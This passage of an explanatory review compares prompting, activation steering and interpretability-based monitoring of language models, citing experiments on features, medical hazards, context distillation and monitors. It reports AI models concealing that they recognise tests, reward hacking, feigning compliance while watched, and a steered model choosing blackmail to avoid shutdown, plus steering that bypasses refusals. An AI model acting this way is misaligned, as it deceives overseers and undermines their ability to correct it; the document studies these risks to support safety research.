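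Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features for green that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. They responded to similar texts and promoted similar words, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature feeds later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that stand for colours in software. When the researchers asked for the hex code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

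They then tested whether a feature's connections to later features could predict its effect. In ten groups of three to five similar features, only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be the right one. The score was:

(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5. Given only the usual descriptions, the model averaged 0.446, hardly better than chance. Adding the connections improved the average to 0.355. The test covered only ten groups, but it suggests that the usual description of a feature is little help in predicting what steering with it will do.

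### Missed medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers could correct a model's mistakes when its activations seemed to contain the right answer. They gave two models 400 medical messages, and doctors judged that 144 described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the hazards. Steerling-8B, which is designed to pass information through 33,732 labelled concepts that a user can turn up or down, detected 51.

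Linear probes on Qwen's activations separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models act on this information:

| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
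| SAE hazard features raised | Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Difference vector at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Difference vector at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling results cover only the messages that a doctor wrote for the study. Changing random concepts worked about as well as changing the relevant ones, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. The best vector on Qwen raised the number of hazards detected from 65 to 80 out of 144, a net gain of 15. It left 60 of the original 79 errors uncorrected, even though Basu and colleagues had calculated it from the same cases they tested it on, which should have helped it.

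They describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. They calculated it by subtracting the share of hazards the model recognised from the probe's AUROC, but these are different kinds of measure. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The layer-23 probe classified 96 percent of all the messages correctly, and Qwen answered correctly for 70 percent.

Even this gap may be weak evidence of what the model knows. Doctors wrote half of the messages, and that half contained 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real messages from patients on a US public health insurance programme and contained 12. A probe that only recognised which half a message came from would get 80 percent of the cases right and have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probes also scored 0.964 at the first layer measured, where the model has done little processing, so much of their accuracy probably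 came from the wording of the messages.

The error count may also be too high, because the program that scored Qwen's answers searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and could miss an answer that told staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search counted 105 hazards as recognised, so about half of the 79 supposed misses may have been correct answers in different words. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias their estimates of steering's effect, because they scored the steered answers with the original search too. But they also used that search to sort the cases from which they built the vector, so the vector may partly represent a way of phrasing advice.

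The SAE result of exactly zero effect should also be treated with caution. Replacing activations with an SAE's version of them normally changes a model's predictions at least slightly. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but a software error that kept the intervention from reaching the model would also give exactly zero. The SAE was also weak, since it was trained on only about 63,000 tokens and had 1,455 features active per token.

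The study therefore gives modest evidence that single-layer steering is a poor way to correct such errors. It doesn't show that a prompt would have done better, because Basu and colleagues tried a safety prompt only on Steerling. One of their suggestions is to use the probe without steering, to flag messages for a person to check. If the probe's accuracy held up on new messages, this would catch far more hazards than the steering vector did.

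Two months later, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) took a more hopeful position in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, though not in reply to this study. They think the field mainly lacks suitable standards for judging its work, and propose asking whether a finding leads to concrete decisions or interventions outside interpretability research. Flagging messages for a doctor would count as a practical use under this standard, even if nobody ever learned to correct the model itself.

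### The turn towards monitoring

Large interpretability teams have shifted towards research with practical uses. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on problems where experiments could show whether a method helped. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had mainly tried to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. It now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

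One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions.

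Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two additional copies of the model, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to try to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

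When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle come to use a phrase to mean something different from what a human reader would understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

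Probes can detect one known behaviour with less compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it while a model is working.

Lindsey says that Anthropic's monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That standard is hard to meet when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these cases while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct. Such a monitor could still help people choose which conversations to check more closely.

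A false alarm also does less damage than a bad intervention, because it doesn't change the model's answer unless someone acts on it. A direction that is too crude for steering may therefore be good enough for monitoring. Steering can also support monitoring. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests, but steering it away from recognising tests raised the misalignment rate to about 8 percent. As with the later Claude models, though, a side effect of the steering vector could explain part of that increase.

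### Using a prompt and a vector together

Developers can combine prompting and steering. In the IFEval tests in *Steer Like the LLM*, Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7 percent of formatting instructions with the prompt alone. Adding steering at a single layer with Prompt Steering Replacement, the method that learns a separate strength for each token, raised this to 93.1 percent and cut failures by about half.

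Prompting and steering may work well together because the prompt supplies details that the steering vector lacks, such as the number of sections. But on some of the other models, combining them made answers less coherent. When a prompt already works well, steering has little to add and can push activations past the useful range.

Another combination uses detection to decide when to steer. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (2025) introduces MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), in which a small helper model reads the activations and estimates how likely the main model is to be wrong. MERA steers only if an error seems likely, which protects answers that are already correct. In the medical study, a good helper model could have prevented some of the lost detections, but it wouldn't have made the vector better at correcting the missed hazards.

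### Putting the effect of a prompt into the weights

A developer who has found a good prompt can also train its effect into the model. In context distillation, the original model reads an instruction P and a request x, and a copy sees only the request. For each token of an answer y, training reduces the difference between their predictions:

loss = KL(p_original(next token | P, x, y so far) ‖ p_copy(next token | x, y so far))

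KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. For example, suppose the original gives "Certainly" a probability of 90 percent and the copy gives it 20 percent. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, the loss is:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

Training changes the copy's weights until its probability for "Certainly" approaches 90 percent without the instruction.

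Askell, Bai and colleagues used this method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) to replace a long prompt that made a model more helpful and honest. CODE, the recent knowledge editor that trained a model to answer as if it had read an explanation of a changed fact, works on the same principle. Its good results on two-step questions suggest that training can build much of a prompt's effect into the weights if it targets how the model behaves after reading the prompt, instead of a single key and value.

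A copy of the model can be trained to behave without an instruction in its prompt the way the original behaves with it. This frees space in the context, and a long conversation can no longer weaken the instruction's effect. But training takes time, and changing the instruction requires training again. The copy also learns the original's lapses, so if the original ignores the instruction in certain situations, the copy will too.

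Some researchers avoid separate training for each instruction by using a second network, called a hypernetwork, to write the weight change. It reads the instruction and produces two small matrices, A and B, for a LoRA adapter:

W → W + BA

A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs only 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to generate this kind of adapter from a written description of a task. HyperSteer similarly generates steering vectors, but it scores lower on new concepts, which suggests that such networks may not handle every request equally well.

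### Steering during training

Steering can also prevent a model from learning an unwanted trait. Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a model on data that is useful but also tends to make it flatter users. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a direction for such a trait, added it to the activations during fine-tuning, and removed it afterwards. Steering towards flattery during training helps prevent it because the added vector already makes the model more likely to predict flattering text, so the weights need to change less to fit the data.

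Suppose that predicting the training text well requires a component of 3 along the flattery direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 3. If a steering vector supplies it during training instead, the weights can stay at 0 along this direction, and the flattery disappears when the developer removes the vector. In practice, the vector supplies only part of the required component, so training can still build some of the trait into the weights.

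Chen and colleagues found that using the vector during training limited the unwanted change in personality and damaged general ability less than steering against the trait after training. A prompt can have a similar effect, as Jose and Stastny's training prompt about reward hacking did. The vector's success is therefore evidence that internal directions can be useful in training, but not that they work better than text.

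Developers can go further and build a means of control into the model from the start. The July 2026 entries on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* include modular pretraining, a method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules. Developers can then switch off a module for users who shouldn't have that knowledge. With the usual SAE or weight edit, someone has to find the knowledge after training, when it could be anywhere in the network. Modular pretraining avoids that search, but developers must decide before training what they will later want to control.

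### When a model understands but doesn't comply

A prompt works through the model's own interpretation of the text. If a model understands an instruction but has learned not to follow it, better wording may not help, and the model might even appear to comply while somebody is watching. Safety researchers want internal control largely for this case. Yet AxBench, SteerEval and most of the other comparisons used models that developers had trained to follow instructions, and tested them on harmless tasks such as mentioning baseball. Prompting's lead in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how well it would control an uncooperative model.

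There is some evidence that steering can work where prompts fail. Steered models resisted jailbreaks better than models given safety prompts, and steering also got past the refusals of a model with extra safety training. However, both results concern refusal, which seems to be unusually easy to control with a single direction. Someone trying to stop a model from secretly sabotaging computer code might not find a direction that works as well.

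Internal methods also depend on the model. A steering vector changes an activation, but the later layers determine what effect the change has. Researchers who build the vector from answers the model gave under an instruction, as Heyman and Vandeputte do, need a model that follows the instruction at least some of the time. If the model only pretended to comply, the vector could represent that pretense.

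Vectors from ordinary labelled text avoid this problem, but they may represent talk about a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Anthropic found this when it tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model normally refused to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down in a fictional scenario. Only one of the features made it choose blackmail when the researchers steered with it, although another had looked very similar. The second feature's connections suggested that it was about describing a willingness to act. Researchers trying to suppress desperation could easily have chosen the wrong feature.

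Prompts have weaknesses even in cooperative models. Ostermann and colleagues rate the reliability of prompting as mixed, because results can change with the wording of an instruction or the order of its examples. They rate most steering methods as more reliable, which is hard to accept for difference-in-means vectors because these often backfired in Braun's tests. Applying the same vector every time doesn't guarantee the same change in behaviour.

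A fair test would start with two versions of one model, trained to behave alike except that one follows a certain kind of instruction and the other resists it. The resistant version should show that it understands the instruction, for example by explaining it correctly, and should break it only in some situations. The people trying to control it should not know which situations, because they could then build a steering vector from labelled examples of the behaviour they are supposed to discover.

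A fair test should give each method the same number of examples and the same amount of tuning. The prompt should therefore be improved over many attempts, whereas AxBench tried only one. The test should also include fine-tuning as another baseline, measure relevance, fluency and general ability as well as compliance, and repeat each steering experiment with random vectors of the same length. It should also include a monitor that passes suspicious answers to a person without changing the model, since this may prevent more harm than either prompting or steering.

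If prompting does well mainly because models have learned to follow instructions, its lead should shrink or disappear in the resistant version. If steering gets worse by the same amount, it must depend on the model's cooperation too. Researchers would have to repeat the test with several ways of producing the resistance, because a habit from a short round of fine-tuning could be much easier to remove than one from long training.
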